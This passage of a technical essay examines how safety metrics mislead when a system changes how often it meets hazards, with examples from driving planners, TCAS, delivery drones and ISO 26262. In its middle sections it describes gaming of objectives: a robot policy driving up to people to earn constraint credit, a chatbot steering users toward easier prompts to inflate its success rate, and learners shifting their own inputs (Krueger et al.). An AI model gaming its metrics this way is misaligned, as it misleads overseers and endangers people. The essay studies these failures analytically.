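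IDM is a car-following rule that was already more than twenty years old. Its low open-loop score is partly unfair, because it loses points for choosing a different lane from the human driver even if it then drives well. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the closed-loop test may favour IDM because the reacting cars follow a similar rule. That similarity can't explain much of IDM's lead, though, since IDM scored 76 even when the other cars only replayed their recordings.

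Learned planners have since improved a great deal in closed loop. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists scores on the same set of nuPlan scenarios. Diffusion Planner, which is purely learned, scores 89.9 when the other cars replay the recording and 82.8 when they react. CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning and therefore on states it reached itself, scores 91.3 and 90.6. PDM-Closed still scores slightly higher than both. Training on its own states may explain why CaRL's score drops so little when traffic reacts, but the two learned planners also differ in other ways.

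Low open-loop error still doesn't predict good driving. In UniAD, a model that turns camera images into a planned path, Look replaced only the learned planner with each of sixteen textbook methods. He measured each planner's open-loop error, which is how far its path was from the human driver's in recorded scenes. He then had the planners drive in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images and adds cars that block the planner's car, cross its path or steer at it.

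| Planner, using UniAD's perception | Open-loop error, metres | Closed-loop score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD's own learned planner | 0.947 | 32.0 |
| Lane centre with sampled trajectories | 0.735 | 34.9 |
| Random tree search with sampled trajectories | 0.790 | 30.7 |
| Drivable-path search with optimisation | 0.871 | 41.8 |
| Grid search with short arcs | 1.341 | 35.7 |

Across all sixteen textbook planners, the rank correlation between low error and high driving score is only about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found a similarly weak correlation between error and driving score for seven planners on another closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive. It was −0.36, where −1 would be ideal, and wasn't statistically significant.

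Look's results also show that poor perception didn't cause all the crashes. UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception. All the textbook planners collided less often per step than UniAD's, but most did so partly by driving more slowly and covering less of the route.

Better open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving more accurately. NAVSIM uses recorded scenes but checks whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress over the next four seconds. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores for eight planners, though this is a small sample and the scores come from several papers. SafeDrive had the best collision score on NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but it ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues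 attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly.

A planner can score highly on NAVSIM without observing the traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored data from earlier drives at the same place, so it had information about the road but not the cars currently on it. Its score fell only from 93.7 to 91.1. It drove more cautiously, and its speed and braking at the start of each scene often indicated what to do for the next four seconds. The same change reduced performance much more in two closed-loop tests.

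*VLG-Drive* (2026) reports another mismatch. The planner DVGT-2 scores 90.3 on NAVSIM, but in HUGSIM it scored about 5 points lower than LTF, a planner supplied with the simulator. Löwens and colleagues list a version of LTF that scores 86.4 on NAVSIM.

Compounding error is only one cause of these gaps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes them partly to the change from the expert's states to the planner's own, but adds that open-loop tests often penalise valid alternatives and that closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and the car's controls. The closed-loop scores also combine collisions with progress and comfort, so they don't measure entry frequency.

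### A limit on failures per hazard rewards extra hazards

A policy can also meet more hazards because its objective pays it to. Suppose the designers limit failures per hazard entry, perhaps because a nuclear analyst would state a safeguard's reliability this way. If $F$ is the number of failures in an episode and $p$ is the limit, the requirement is $\mathbb{E}[F]/N(\pi) \le p$. Multiplying by the entry frequency gives

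$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[F] - p\,N(\pi) \le 0$$

A hazard entry that leads to failure with probability $g$ therefore adds $g - p$ to the left-hand side, so each entry into a hazard whose failure probability is below the limit $p$ makes the constraint easier to satisfy.

In an invented example, the robot meets 2 hard hazards per episode, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and the limit is an average of 0.0005 failures per hazard. The robot exceeds the limit, but it can bring its average down to the limit by also meeting enough easy hazards, each with a failure probability of 0.0001.

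| Hazards per episode | Failures per episode | Failures per hazard | Failures minus credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hard | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 hard, 18 easy | 0.0038 | 0.00019 | −0.0062 |
| 14 hard, 18 easy | 0.0158 | 0.00049 | −0.0002 |

Adding 18 easy hazards cuts failures per hazard by four fifths but nearly doubles the total cost. It also leaves room under the limit for 12 more hard hazards. The policy in the last row satisfies the limit but causes almost eight times as many collisions as the policy that violates it.

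Training could produce a policy that exploits this loophole without anyone planning it. Many programs enforce a constraint by subtracting a multiplier $\lambda$ times its cost from the reward, so the robot would be maximising reward minus $\lambda F$ plus $\lambda p$ for every hazard entry. If $\lambda$ were 10,000 minutes per failure, for example, each entry would earn a bonus of 5 minutes, while the expected penalty for an easy hazard would be only 1 minute. The robot could gain 4 minutes each time by driving up to people who can see it coming and then braking. It could even roll back and forth across the edge of the hazard set in front of someone standing still.

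A limit on total cost, $\mathbb{E}[F] \le d$, removes the credit. Each extra hazard then adds $g \ge 0$ to the cost, so one hazard can't offset another. But the policy can still spend its budget on hazards that bring other rewards. With the same multiplier, an easy hazard is worth entering whenever it saves more than a minute. If new brakes made every hazard ten times safer, the budget of 0.002 would allow ten times as many hazards, and the designers might get faster deliveries instead of fewer collisions. The policy would stay within its budget, but people in the warehouse would have many more close encounters with the robot. The designers can prevent this by also limiting the entry frequency itself.

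*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes a close parallel in chatbot evaluation. In its invented example, two models both succeed at 90% of routine writing tasks, but the better model succeeds at 70% of difficult tasks and the weaker one at 30%. Users who get an excellent first answer then ask for something difficult. Because the better model gives more excellent answers, it receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones in the second turn, while the weaker model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model's success rate averages 81.1% over the two turns, and the weaker model's averages 86.65%.

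Li notes that a model can therefore raise its average by steering users toward easier prompts, without getting better at any of them. Her analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real models do this. She recommends reporting the mix of tasks and the success rate for each kind of task. For the robot, that would mean reporting the entry mix and the conditional cost of each kind of hazard.

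### Learners that change their own inputs

The formula for the limit explicitly credits extra hazards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that changing the training procedure can also lead a learner to exploit an incentive it previously ignored. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads to fewer dangerous situations. But a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could also improve its score by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

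Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests for this. In the prediction test, the learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and makes the next prediction easier.

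The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should maximize only the current reward and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to get more later.

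Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed, even though the score and the individual learners' algorithm had not changed. Learners that happened to improve their own future inputs had better scores at selection time, so the procedure copied them.

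Replacing this selection with an outer training loop based on REINFORCE also produced failures, but only when the loop summed rewards over more than one step. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs of the dilemma, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with the higher rewards that follow cooperation.

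A company could create such an outer loop by hand. Suppose it trains twenty versions of the robot's emergency braking on short trials that begin inside the hazard set, so that training does not reward any version for seeking out hazards. If the company then keeps the versions with the fewest failures per hazard in real warehouses, it favours those that happen to meet many easy hazards. After several rounds of copying and retraining, the robot could come to meet many easy hazards as part of its normal behaviour.

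Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that improves later conditions in one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner, so selection no longer favours it. Context swapping returned both tests to nearly normal results, except that groups of ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

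Context swapping did not work well in a more complex simulation of a news recommender, where the articles shown changed users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60% and caused less below that, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

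## Conflicts caused by aircraft collision avoidance

A collision avoidance system can also cause collisions. If an aircraft in level flight receives an instruction to descend, it may descend into another aircraft that would have passed safely below. Aviation researchers count such cases separately from the collisions that the system fails to prevent. To tell the two apart, they simulate every encounter with and without the system. Because both simulations start from the same encounter, they leave out any later encounters that the manoeuvre leads to.

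### Simulating each encounter twice

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, shortly before a possible collision, gives the pilot an instruction called an advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS is mandatory on large transport aircraft and is a last resort if air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. Researchers measure its safety by counting near mid-air collisions (near-collisions), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

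*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the standard method, which simulates each encounter with and without the system. Both simulations use the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random events. They are identical until the system issues an advisory and the pilot responds, so any difference in the outcome comes from the advisory. An alert counts as necessary if the simulation without the system ends in a near-collision.

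There are six possible outcomes. "Conflict" here means a near-collision.

| Outcome | Near-collision without the system | Alert | Near-collision with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection (CR) | No | No | No |
| False alarm (FA) | No | Yes | No |
| Induced conflict (IC) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct detection (CD) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late alert (LA) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missed detection (MD) | Yes | No | Yes |

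Three yes-or-no questions would normally allow eight combinations, but without an alert the two simulations can't end differently, which rules out two of them.

The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If all encounters are equally likely, it follows from the counts:

$$RR = \frac{MD + LA + IC}{CD + MD + LA} = \underbrace{\frac{MD + LA}{CD + MD + LA}}_{\text{unresolved}} + \underbrace{\frac{IC}{CD + MD + LA}}_{\text{induced}}$$

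In an invented example, 1,000 of 300,000 encounters end in a near-collision without the system. With the system, 15 of these near-collisions still happen, 5 because it gave no alert and 10 because the alert came too late. Another 5 near-collisions happen only with the system. The risk ratio is (15 + 5)/1,000 = 0.02, of which 0.015 is unresolved and 0.005, a quarter of the total, is induced.

The unresolved part is the probability that a near-collision still happens with the system, given that it would have happened without it. The numerator of the induced part comes from the 299,000 encounters that would have ended safely, so that part isn't a probability. If there were twice as many of these encounters, the same system would induce about 10 near-collisions instead of 5, and the risk ratio would rise to 0.025. A system that issued poor alerts in enough harmless encounters could even have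 a risk ratio above 1.

In the entry split, an encounter is a hazard entry and a near-collision has a cost of 1. The risk ratio compares two conditional costs averaged over the same mix of entries.

### A logic optimised on a model

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand and revised them over several decades. Kochenderfer and colleagues instead used dynamic programming to compute a set of rules, called the logic. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process with separate costs for collisions and alerts, then found the advisory with the lowest expected future cost in each state.

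ACAS X, the family of systems developed to succeed TCAS, follows this approach. Its designers put data from real flights into a model and optimise the logic on that model by dynamic programming. The logic is therefore a computed policy rather than one learned from flight experience.

To test their early version, Kochenderfer and colleagues drew 500,000 encounters from an encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic flight paths for two aircraft in the last minute or so before they are closest. It was built from nine months of US radar data. They deliberately oversampled dangerous encounters and corrected for this by weighting the results. The other aircraft, called the intruder, had no collision-avoidance system. The results, converted to one million encounters, were:

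| Outcome per million encounters | TCAS 7.1 | Optimised logic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | 489,000 | 869,000 |
| False alarm | 508,000 | 128,000 |
| Induced conflict | 36 | 85 |
| Correct detection | 2,930 | 2,880 |
| Late alert | 61 | 45 |
| Missed detection | 0 | 63 |

The optimised logic alerted in 13% of encounters and TCAS in 51%, but the optimised logic induced more than twice as many near-collisions. About one in 1,500 of its alerts induced a near-collision, compared with one in 14,000 for TCAS.

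These counts ignore altimeter bias, which can make two aircraft appear further apart vertically than they are. Including it increases both risk ratios:

| | TCAS 7.1 | Optimised logic |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved part | 0.0289 | 0.0919 |
| Induced part | 0.0264 | 0.0443 |
| Risk ratio | 0.0554 | 0.136 |

Both systems prevented most near-collisions, but about two and a half times as many remained with the optimised logic as with TCAS. TCAS itself caused nearly half of those that remained with it, and an evaluation that measured only how often it failed to prevent a near-collision would have missed the ones it caused.

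The optimised logic did worse partly because it couldn't change an advisory after issuing it. In one simulated encounter, the intruder was climbing, so the logic issued an advisory to descend and pass underneath. The intruder then levelled off, and the two aircraft nearly collided. TCAS also issued an advisory to descend, but later increased the descent rate, and the aircraft passed safely. The optimised logic also did not account for horizontal motion and treated noisy measurements as exact.

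Kochenderfer and colleagues prove that no policy with the same alert rate as an optimal policy can have a lower rate of near-collisions. The proof holds only within the model used for the optimisation, and the test used a more realistic model. The figures also don't describe ACAS X, because its later versions can strengthen or reverse an advisory.

### When the other pilot ignores the advisory

TCAS performs much better when both aircraft carry it, because the two units coordinate their advisories. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) also simulated 500,000 encounters from the US model and varied the intruder's equipment and its pilot's response.

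| Intruder | Risk ratio, version 7.1 | Unresolved part | Induced part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, pilot follows advisories | 1.59% | 1.28% | 0.31% |
| Has TCAS, pilot ignores advisories | 9.61% | 5.34% | 4.27% |

When the other pilot ignores the advisories, the unresolved part of the risk ratio is about four times as high and the induced part about fourteen times. An advisory that is safe if the other aircraft climbs can be dangerous if that aircraft descends. Version 7.1 improved the rules for reversing an advisory in such cases, after TCAS had failed to reverse one before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The improvement was small, since the risk ratio for an unresponsive pilot was 9.85% with version 7.0.

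In the 2009 study, TCAS version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 12.29% against an intruder without TCAS, more than twice the 5.54% that Kochenderfer and colleagues later found. Part of the difference may come from the intruder's altitude reports, which were in steps of 100 feet in the 2009 study and 25 feet in the later one. A risk ratio therefore depends on the other aircraft's equipment and behaviour as well as on the system itself.

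The risk ratio also depends on the mix of encounters. Espindle and colleagues found that TCAS version 7.0, against intruders without TCAS, had a risk ratio of 10.8% if the intruder flew level and 16.1% if it climbed or descended. About 70% of the intruders flew level, so the overall ratio was about 12.5%. An older European encounter model, in which only 35% to 55% of aircraft flew level, gave 23.1% for the same version. Reweighting the US results to 45% level flight would give only about 14%, so the European encounters must also have differed in other ways.

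### What the encounter model holds fixed

The US encounter model comes from 24 million flight hours of radar data, which contained 393,077 encounters, or 0.0163 per flight hour. Espindle and colleagues multiply this rate by the probability that an encounter ends in a near-collision without TCAS, about 0.0031, and by the risk ratio. For two aircraft with version 7.1 and pilots who follow their advisories, this gives

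$$0.0163 \times 0.0031 \times 0.0159 \approx 8 \times 10^{-7}$$

near-collisions per flight hour, or about one in 1.2 million flight hours.

They use the same encounter rate for each version of TCAS, so this is a fixed-frequency estimate. The estimate includes harm that TCAS causes within an encounter. If an aircraft descends into an intruder that would have passed below it, the simulation counts an induced near-collision. But if the aircraft avoids the intruder and meets another aircraft three minutes later, the second encounter is not counted because the simulation has already ended.

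The encounter rate could also change for other reasons. It would rise if controllers relied on a better collision-avoidance system to let aircraft fly closer together. Traffic and procedures also affect it greatly, as shown by the European data, which had only 0.0023 encounters per flight hour, a seventh of the US rate.

Treating the encounter rate as fixed is a reasonable approximation for a system that acts only in the last minute when the sky is fairly empty, because most of the surrounding airspace contains no other aircraft for the manoeuvre to affect. The approximation gets worse as traffic gets denser.

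Espindle and colleagues checked one such risk near Boston. Version 7.1 replaces some instructions to adjust vertical speed with a simpler instruction to level off, because pilots had sometimes adjusted it in the wrong direction. But an aircraft that levels off unexpectedly could get in the way of a third aircraft. They simulated recorded encounters, including the other aircraft nearby, and found no additional advisories involving those aircraft. This is good evidence for that change in that airspace, although they could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded cases.

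### Adding a third aircraft

Simulations can also include some knock-on effects by adding a third aircraft to the encounter. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) simulated one aircraft with TCAS version 7.0 and two intruders without it. The radar data contained 3,803 encounters with more than one intruder, too few to build a complete new model, so the study generated two-aircraft encounters and added a plausible third aircraft to each. It then examined the 253,720 simulated encounters in which TCAS had to deal with both intruders at once.

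| Near-collisions involving the aircraft with TCAS | One intruder | Two intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Unresolved | 316 | 700 |
| Induced | 203 | 1,055 |

Adding a third aircraft roughly doubled the number of unresolved near-collisions and increased the number of induced ones fivefold. With TCAS in use, induced near-collisions made up 39% of all near-collisions when there was one intruder and 60% when there were two. Some increase is to be expected, because the aircraft can come too close to either of two intruders.

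In one example, TCAS issued an advisory to descend, which would have resolved the original encounter safely. It then detected another aircraft below and issued a new advisory to neither climb nor descend. The aircraft avoided the first intruder but nearly collided with the second. An earlier warning about the second intruder might have prevented both near-collisions.

Despite these results, TCAS is safer when it responds to both intruders. Billingsley and colleagues found that the risk ratio would have been about five times as high if it had responded to only one. However, their model still covers only about a minute, and they identified three-aircraft encounters by looking for closest approaches within 10 seconds of each other. The model therefore leaves out cases where the manoeuvre itself causes a conflict with a third aircraft several minutes later.

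### Measuring knock-on conflicts

To count those later conflicts, researchers have to simulate all the traffic in an area continuously. A group at Delft University of Technology does this for delivery drones, which may one day fly at much higher densities than today's aircraft. In the Delft studies, two drones are in conflict if their current courses would bring them too close within a set look-ahead time, which is an earlier and milder event than a near-collision. If they do come too close, they have a loss of separation. The minimum horizontal distance is 50 metres.

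Since avoiding one conflict can create another, the researchers use the domino effect parameter to measure the overall change in the number of conflicts:

$$DEP = \frac{n_{\text{on}} - n_{\text{off}}}{n_{\text{off}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{on}}$ is the number of conflicts when the drones try to avoid each other, and $n_{\text{off}}$ is the number when they follow their planned routes. If avoidance raises the number of conflicts from 1,000 to 1,300, the parameter is 0.3. It is negative if avoidance reduces the number.

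If we treat each conflict as a hazard entry, DEP is the relative change in entry frequency. When the mix of entries stays the same, the true expected cost is $1 + DEP$ times an estimate that assumes a fixed entry frequency, so DEP is also the error as a fraction of that estimate. For the warehouse robot whose entries rose from 2 to 8, DEP is 3.

Unlike the risk ratio, the domino effect parameter doesn't separate the conflicts that avoidance prevents from those it causes. If avoidance prevents 200 conflicts and causes 200 others, the parameter is zero. A positive value doesn't prove a chain reaction, either. Drones that take detours arrive later, so more of them are in the air at once, and that alone can increase the number of conflicts.

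### A learned method that acts earlier

*Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) compares a learned policy with a geometric method called Modified Voltage Potential. The geometric method responds only to predicted conflicts, up to 300 seconds ahead in this study, and calculates the smallest course change that would avoid them. When two drones are in conflict, these changes automatically move them in opposite directions.

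The learned policy receives information about the four nearest drones, whether or not they are in conflict, and can change heading and speed every second. A second version can also change altitude. During training, the policy received a penalty of 1 for every loss of separation anywhere in the simulated airspace. This discouraged actions that caused problems for other drones, but each drone's penalty also included losses it had nothing to do with.

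The simulation covered a square about 22 kilometres on each side (144 square nautical miles). The policy trained with 576 drones in the air at once, and the researchers then tested it on new routes with 288, 576 and 863 drones.

By the end of training, the version without altitude control resolved 99.7% of its conflicts. It still had more losses of separation than the geometric method on the same training routes, because its wider turns caused more conflicts.

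The results on new routes were better at low density. With 288 drones, the learned policy without altitude control had about as many conflicts as the geometric method but fewer losses of separation. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the policy acting earlier. It often turned sharply when another drone was approaching head-on from far away, and it kept clear of nearby drones that weren't yet in conflict but could be after a small turn.

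With 863 drones, more than it had trained with, the learned policy had slightly fewer conflicts than the geometric method but prevented fewer losses of separation. A comparison of conflicts alone would therefore have made the learned policy look better. Its caution probably became a disadvantage, since a drone that tries to avoid many others at once may not get clear of any of them. The policy also had no information about drones beyond the nearest four.

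When both methods could also change altitude, the learned policy had far fewer conflicts than the geometric method and a lower domino effect parameter. All the drones started at the same height, and the policy spread them out by sending some up and others down. The policy reduced its own hazards, but much of the benefit depends on empty airspace above and below. With traffic already at several heights, the same manoeuvres might cause conflicts instead.

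### More conflicts but fewer losses

A follow-up study, *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022), combined the two methods. The geometric method still calculated each manoeuvre, but a learned policy chose how far ahead to look, up to 600 seconds, and whether to change heading, speed or altitude. Without avoidance, the training routes produced about 1,800 conflicts and 600 losses of separation in 20 minutes, so about one conflict in three led to a loss.

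The learned part of this hybrid usually acted early. With heading and speed control only, it looked 426 seconds ahead on average, while the geometric method used a fixed 300 seconds. When it could also use altitude, it looked 512 seconds ahead for manoeuvres that changed only heading and speed, and 137 seconds ahead for those that changed all three. A climb or descent quickly takes a drone out of the main layer of traffic, so the drone can wait longer before manoeuvring.

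The table compares both learned methods with the geometric method in tests with heading and speed control.

| Drones in the air | Learned policy: conflicts | Learned policy: losses of separation | Hybrid: conflicts | Hybrid: losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | Similar | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| 576 (as in training) | Similar | Similar | More | Fewer |
| 863 | Slightly fewer | More | More | Fewer |

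The hybrid had fewer losses of separation than the geometric method at all three densities, although it had a higher domino effect parameter and its drones flew longer routes. It had fewer losses because a smaller share of its conflicts led to one. In an invented example for the training routes, the geometric method has 2,000 conflicts and 1 in 100 leads to a loss, which gives 20 losses. The hybrid has 3,000 conflicts and 1 in 200 leads to a loss, which gives 15. The hybrid is safer in this example, although its domino effect parameter is about 0.67, compared with about 0.11 for the geometric method.

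Extra conflicts don't always mean extra danger. Many of the hybrid's conflicts were short, and Ribeiro and colleagues point to earlier research in which conflicts helped to spread aircraft out. But the remaining losses were slightly more severe on average, possibly because the hybrid had prevented the milder ones. The simulations also assumed that each drone knew the others' exact positions. If positions were uncertain, looking 500 seconds ahead would produce many false conflicts and unnecessary manoeuvres.

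Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that learned policies could not yet outperform geometric methods at resolving conflicts directly. Learning was more successful at preventing them. In simulated city airspace divided into layers, a learned method chose which headings to allow in each layer, based on the expected traffic. This led to fewer conflicts, fewer losses of separation and faster flights than a fixed layout designed for evenly spread traffic.

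## Exposure to hazards in automated driving

Car engineers use the term "exposure" for the likelihood of being in a dangerous situation, the counterpart of entry frequency. When a person drives, engineers can measure exposure from traffic data and treat it as a fixed input. An automated driving system chooses its speed, following distance and often its lane, so it partly determines how often it has to brake hard or swerve.

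### Three ratings for every fault

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Analysts pair each possible malfunction with each driving situation in which it could hurt someone, such as weak brakes with a pedestrian on a fast road. They then rate each pair on three scales, described by de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*:

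| Scale | What analysts rate | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | 0: no injuries | 3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How likely the situation is | 0: incredible | 4: high probability |
| Controllability | How well the people involved could avoid the harm | 0: controllable in general | 3: difficult or impossible to control |

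The sum of the ratings determines how strictly the manufacturer must design and test the function. A sum of 10 leads to the strictest level, ASIL D, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 lead to levels C, B and A. If the sum is below 7 or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

Each point on a scale stands for roughly a factor of ten, so adding the ratings is like multiplying the quantities they represent. The method is therefore a coarse version of the nuclear sum, with exposure as the frequency and the other two ratings as the conditional cost. A fault with the highest severity and controllability ratings needs level D if its exposure rating is 4, but only level B if its exposure rating is 2.

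When a human drives the car, an analyst can estimate exposure reasonably well from driving statistics, much as a nuclear analyst looks up how often plants lose grid power. The driver's routes and habits determine how often she needs full braking power, and a new brake controller hardly changes them. Drivers do adapt somewhat to new equipment, but they still choose where and how fast to drive.

### Braking power and circular reasoning

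An automated driver's earlier decisions affect which situations it gets into. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that exposure is therefore partly a design choice, and that using it as an input risks a circular proof.

One example is a fault that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. This is dangerous with a human driver, who expects stronger brakes when a pedestrian appears. Analysts would estimate how often a driver has to brake much harder than that to avoid an accident. An automated driver that has detected the fault can slow down and leave more room. At 20 metres per second, ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, while one that brakes at 4 needs 50. From 14 metres per second, the car with the fault can also stop in about 25 metres.

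If the designers also specify that braking harder than 3 metres per second squared is uncomfortable, the system will drive in a way that rarely requires braking harder than 4. Warg and colleagues point out that this decision reduces exposure to situations that require hard braking, even though it had no stated safety purpose.

The reasoning becomes circular when analysts use this low exposure to set the safety requirements. They could give the brakes level B instead of D because the car rarely brakes hard, but hard braking is rare only because of a comfort setting that nobody has to guarantee. If a software update later makes the car drive faster and closer to others, it will need to brake hard more often than the analysts assumed.

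The benefit of slowing down for weak brakes also depends on whether the system does so. De Gelder and colleagues simulated an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and limited its braking to 3 metres per second squared without changing its rule for following distance. When the car ahead slowed down, the estimated injury risk was about 50 times as high as with normal brakes.

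A single exposure rating also leaves out differences between places and times. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run across some streets much more often than others. An automated car could use local information about both, but a rating fixed during development can't reflect it. The list of possible situations is also practically endless unless the car operates under very narrow conditions, so Warg and colleagues doubt that analysts could show their list was complete.

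### Limits on outcomes

Warg and colleagues propose top-level safety requirements that limit how often each kind of harm may happen, without specifying situations. Their quantitative risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightening someone to killing them. Designers then sort possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian below 10 km/h, and give each type its own limit. The list of types is complete by definition, because the types cover every possible incident without overlapping.

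If $f_{jk}$ is the frequency with which incidents of type $k$ lead to consequence $j$, the norm requires

$$\sum_k f_{jk} < f_j^{\max} \quad \text{for every } j$$

In an example from Warg and colleagues, 70% of slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The table adds invented frequencies per hour of driving and an invented severity split for faster collisions.

| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Limit | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
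|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| 10 to 70 km/h | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Maximum in the norm | | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

If regulators lowered the maximum for deaths to 10⁻⁸, the designers would have to more than halve the limit for faster collisions. The values in the other two columns already meet that maximum.

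In constrained MDP terms, each class of harm is a separate cost with its own budget. The designers can stay within each budget by avoiding hazards, responding better to them, or both. The norm can also limit incidents without a collision, such as the example's passes within a metre of a pedestrian or cyclist at more than 10 km/h. Limiting these close passes is very similar to limiting hazard entries.

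The norm doesn't show that a car will meet the limits. One death in 50 million hours, the total in the table, is far too rare to measure before release. Designers have to predict the rate from the sensors, the driving style and the traffic, which again requires an estimate of exposure. Warg and colleagues leave this to the functional safety concept, the next stage of the design, where engineers also work out how much braking power the car needs. The advantage of this order is that a cautious driving style becomes part of the safety argument. If the prediction depends on the car keeping a long distance, doing so becomes a requirement.

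Warg and colleagues do not set the acceptable frequencies, and they warn that a low total can hide an unacceptable distribution, for example if all those killed were children. They also find it harder to define incidents that the car causes between other road users without being involved itself. Such incidents are likely to appear in crash records as caused by someone else.

### How BMW uses scenario rates

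BMW kept scenario rates as an input. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind the company's first Level 3 system, in which the car drives itself and the driver can look away but must take over when asked. It works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For short events that require a reaction, which BMW treats like the low-demand mode of IEC 61508, the injury rate is

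$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \times p_b \times p_c \times p_i$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is the hourly rate of the scenario, $p_b$ the probability that the system behaves wrongly, $p_c$ the probability that this leads to a collision, and $p_i$ the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given severity. The three probabilities form the branches of an event tree, and $\lambda_s$ corresponds to the initiating event frequency.

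In one of the framework's examples, a tree falls onto the motorway. In another, the car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped between two lanes, and the automated car will hit the stopped vehicle unless it reacts.

| | Fallen tree, no reaction | Blocked lane, no reaction | Blocked lane, permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario rate per hour | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of wrong behaviour | 1 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
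| Probability of collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of injury | 0.1 (severe) | 0.1 (fatal) | 0.1 (fatal) |
| Injury rate per hour | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

Werling and colleagues assume that one tree falls every five years across all German motorways. A tree is dangerous to the automated car only if it lands between that car and the one ahead, so they calculate the scenario rate from the number of lanes, the average speed in traffic jams and the system's following distance. The following distance is one of the system's driving decisions, so the supposedly external rate depends partly on the system's own behaviour.

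A longer following distance increases this rate, although it makes most other hazards less likely. Doubling the distance, with everything else unchanged, would double the severe-injury rate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In another of the framework's examples, human drivers in traffic jams cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, so the doubled rate would still be less than 1% of the human rate. In this case, the effect of following distance is too small to change the decision to accept the risk.

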